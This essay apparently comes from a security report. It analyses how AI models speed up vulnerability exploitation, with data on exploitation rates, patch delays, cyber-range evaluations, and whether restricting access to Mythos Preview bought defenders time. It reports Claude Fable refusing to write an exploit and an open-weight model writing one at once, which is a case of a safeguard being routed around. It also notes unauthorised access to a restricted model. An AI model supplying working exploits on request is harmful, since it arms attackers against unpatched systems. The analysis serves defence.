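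Open-weight models also make some attacks much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller for difficult work. An attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per attempt, but it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models at hacking even then.

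A measured gap between models can shrink before anyone releases a new model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. The gap closed once the firm added a cheap harness, software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its own tests, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

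### From a hint to an exploit

An attacker may need little more than a publicly posted fix to start looking for a flaw. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, fixed a flaw in a web library and posted the change publicly so that other developers could discuss it. That discussion normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy's website began receiving probes for the same type of flaw within about ten minutes of the post.

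Madhavapeddy then tried to get AI to write an exploit himself. Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards, as the newsletter tl;dr sec reports, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute from a vague description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a mere rumour of a security problem now seems to be enough to get an exploit.

Automated scanners constantly look for this common type of flaw, so the probes might have been a coincidence. The exploit is stronger evidence, because Madhavapeddy produced it himself and knew what the model had been told. But this was a simple flaw in a small library, and a flaw that spans several parts of an operating system would presumably take longer to find from a hint.

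Coordinated disclosure relies on keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Open-source developers usually review fixes in public, so an attacker who watches their discussions may have a working exploit before users can install the fix. A commenter on Schneier's post lists some of Madhavapeddy's proposals, including writing security fixes in private and releasing new versions continuously. A frontier lab could also watch the repositories it depends on and build an urgent fix from source before the official release.

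### What attackers have done so far

The share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has stayed at about 1.4%, even as the number discovered has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

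That share was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It has since fallen, mainly because the number of published flaws grew so fast. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two, or about 0.5%, as of November.

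A falling share doesn't make an operator safer if the number of exploited flaws is rising, and Google's count is rising faster than VulnCheck's. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's monthly average rose from 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026, while exploited zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. If the first count includes all the zero-days, the number of newly exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Greig quotes Google researchers who think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program, because that is easier than finding a new flaw.

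Exploitation also tends to lag publication. The flaws that VulnCheck added to its exploited list in the first half of 2026 had been public for a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Even at the shorter delay, a flaw from Microsoft's record October update would join the list around New Year, so it is too early to know how many of the autumn's discoveries attackers will use.

Over the same autumn, British officials went from warning of a rise in cyberattacks to reporting one. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, though experts had still not seen the exploitation of vulnerabilities keep pace with their discovery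 (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Those attackers combined software meant for security testing with cheap open-weight models or model access from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), which fits VulnCheck's numbers. Criminals seem to be using AI to run familiar attacks faster and against more victims, and most don't need a new zero-day when so many organisations haven't fixed old flaws. A lab that installs updates quickly and protects its passwords should be able to stop most of these attacks.

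### Why the counts say little about states

The companies that record exploitation of software flaws mostly see attacks on many targets. Flaws in website-publishing software such as WordPress made up a third of the 495 that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Patchstack, which tracks flaws in WordPress plugins, was the first to report 70 of them. VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and saw 61 of the flaws used against those machines. If a state used a flaw once, against one AI lab, the attack would probably not reach any of these companies' sensors.

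Google also records zero-days, but only after someone discovers the attack, so its count can't include a flaw that a state is still using in secret. Google says its count for 2025 may not reflect all zero-day exploitation, and every flaw in it already has a patch. The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, less than a third of VulnCheck's total for the first six months.

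AI-assisted attacks are harder still to identify. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit Google had found in an attacker's hands that it believed was developed with AI's help. The exploit could bypass a second login check, and Google thinks that finding it first may have prevented a large-scale attack. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) explains that Google recognised AI's work partly from overly detailed comments in the code and a made-up severity rating, both of which a careful attacker would delete.

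The low exploitation rate of Anthropic's findings also can't show whether states have gained from AI, because it covers only flaws that defenders found and disclosed. A state's own models may be finding others, and RAND's older study of zero-days suggests that separate searches often find different flaws.

### How long each defence takes

Owners can fix their own systems quickly. When researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw that let users run commands on GitHub's servers, GitHub patched its website within six hours and checked its records for signs of earlier attacks, according to tl;dr sec.

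Searching one's own systems is also cheap. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a computing platform it runs, using less than £1,000 of tokens in total. For under £150, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' jobs and data. The attack combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. Many researchers share a training cluster in much the same way, so a lab could learn a lot from a similar search.

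Fixes to other people's code take longer. Wiz used its own tool with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two critical PHP flaws that became public in October. According to the timeline quoted in Willison (2026), Wiz found the flaw on 19 August, confirmed within two days that it could be exploited in two popular website systems, and told the PHP team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a patch on 21 October. For about two months, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it against fully updated websites.

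| Work | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a service you run | GitHub's website | 6 hours after the report |
| Fixing a large program you own | 423 security bugs in Firefox | 1 month |
| Waiting for a volunteer project | PHP | 58 days after the report |
| Installing a released fix | Companies in Moody's study | Median of 87 to 107 days |
| Translating one program into Rust | Reboot's six language interpreters | 28 to 90 hours each, for versions that still failed some tests |
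| Translating many shared libraries | The Great Refactor | Before 2030, if it gets funding |
| Writing new code in Rust | Android | 6 years to cut memory errors from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities |
| Moving an existing proof to a new system | CompCert | About 6 weeks |
| Building small verified components | ARIA's programme | By November 2027 |
| Preparing buildings and hardware for SL5 | SL5 Task Force | 2028 or 2029 |

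The earliest date Anthropic gives for automated AI research is early 2027. A lab that took this date seriously in December 2026 would have time to search and patch its own code, install overdue updates and delete software it doesn't need. It might also translate or verify a few small programs, but it couldn't rewrite an operating system or replace its accelerators in that time.

The date is only an early possibility, and if it slips by a year, ARIA's verified components could be ready in time. Automated research might also shorten some of the longer projects, since a model that can do a researcher's job can probably translate and verify code. It would help less with steps that depend on buildings, chip deliveries or volunteers' consent. It makes sense to start the slow projects now while spending most of the security team's time on work that will finish in weeks.

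### Who gains more from AI

A lab has the complete source code for its own programs, a record of every past change, and machines to test fixes on. It can remove a flaw permanently, and the fix works against every attacker. Garrity concluded in July 2026 that giving defenders advanced models would probably help them more than attackers. Defenders' advantage is smaller for open-source software, because an attacker can read the same code and history.

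An attacker needs only one way in, and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or worry about breaking anyone's programs. Each published patch also gives attackers a clue about which flaw to use on machines that haven't been updated. They may not even need a new flaw. Martin wrote in a September article that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

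Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An exploit either works or fails, so an automated attack system gets immediate feedback, while defenders often get none. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

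Chismon's argument is convincing about running a network but less so about hardening code. Engineers can search and patch a copy of the program without endangering the live one, and a sanitizer or proof checker gives their models feedback about as clear as an attacker's. The defenders' disadvantage begins when somebody has to accept and install the change, which is also where the backlog of AI findings has built up. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action partly by how much it affects and how easily people can reverse it. A lab applying that test could let an agent update a few spare servers on its own, but not the firmware of a whole cluster.

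AI therefore probably favours defenders when the lab owns the code and can change it within hours. It is more likely to favour attackers when the code belongs to a small volunteer project, at least until such projects get more help or labs routinely fix their own copies of it.

### A contest of spending

If finding flaws mainly takes computing time, security may depend on whether attackers or defenders spend more on it. AISI's tests give this view some support, because models tend to get further through a cyber range as they use more tokens.

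In a simple model of such a contest, a program has 100 equally well-hidden flaws, and each side finds half of the flaws it hasn't yet found with every $1 million it spends. If both sides spend $1 million, the defender fixes 50 flaws and the attacker finds about half of the other 50, which leaves the attacker with about 25 usable flaws. If the attacker still spends $1 million, the defender would have to spend $10 million to cut the attacker's chance of having even one usable flaw to about 5%.

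Real defenders should do somewhat better than this calculation suggests. They can share the cost, since one fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Attackers who use the same models as defenders will also tend to find the same flaws, whereas the calculation assumes the two searches are independent. But real flaws aren't equally well hidden, and the last few could cost far more to find than the first 50.

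Safe languages and proofs eliminate whole classes of flaws. If the trusted base is sound, attackers won't find a buffer overflow in safe Rust code or break a proved property, however much they spend.

Defenders still have to find the flaws that a rewrite doesn't remove, though. If 70 of the 100 flaws in the example were memory errors and a rewrite removed them all, the defender would need to spend a little over $8 million on the other 30 to reach the same 5%. The rewrite saves less than $2 million of searching because each further million halves whatever is left. Removing a class of flaws helps most when little else can go wrong, as in a short program that only guards a key. A large program full of permission checks can have many other kinds of flaws, so defenders must keep searching it.

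Labs also keep adding code, much of it written by their own models. If a codebase doubles in size in a year, at least half of its lines are less than a year old, and Google's experience with Android suggests that recent code has most of the flaws. The 522 bugs that FM-Agent found were all in AI-written systems that developers had already tested. The code-review company Greptile now tries to identify which model wrote a change so that a different one can review it, according to tl;dr sec. A lab could also have its models write new programs in Rust, which would be far easier than translating them later.

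### Whether restricting access bought time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Its lead over other closed models was short. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers unrestricted use of the same abilities.

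The lead over open-weight models mattered more. AISI estimated it at four to seven months, so it would have run out between early August and early November. Organisations that could fix their own code, such as Mozilla, used the time well. But on 2 November, near the end of that range, open-source maintainers had still not patched about 88% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented. Exploitation didn't surge over the summer, but criminals had plenty of older flaws to use, so it might not have surged even without the restriction. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April through a contractor.

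OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards. It had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results later supported that rating. How long defenders have to prepare therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold and how soon an open-weight model catches up. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Claude Fable wouldn't help Madhavapeddy test a flaw in his own project's code, while a model that any attacker could download did so at once. Giving verified maintainers fuller access would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't give them more time to review patches.

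Frontier labs have the longest head start because they can use their strongest models to secure their own systems and dependencies before releasing those models. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would get the same abilities without the safeguards, and could use them to attack software the lab hadn't finished fixing.
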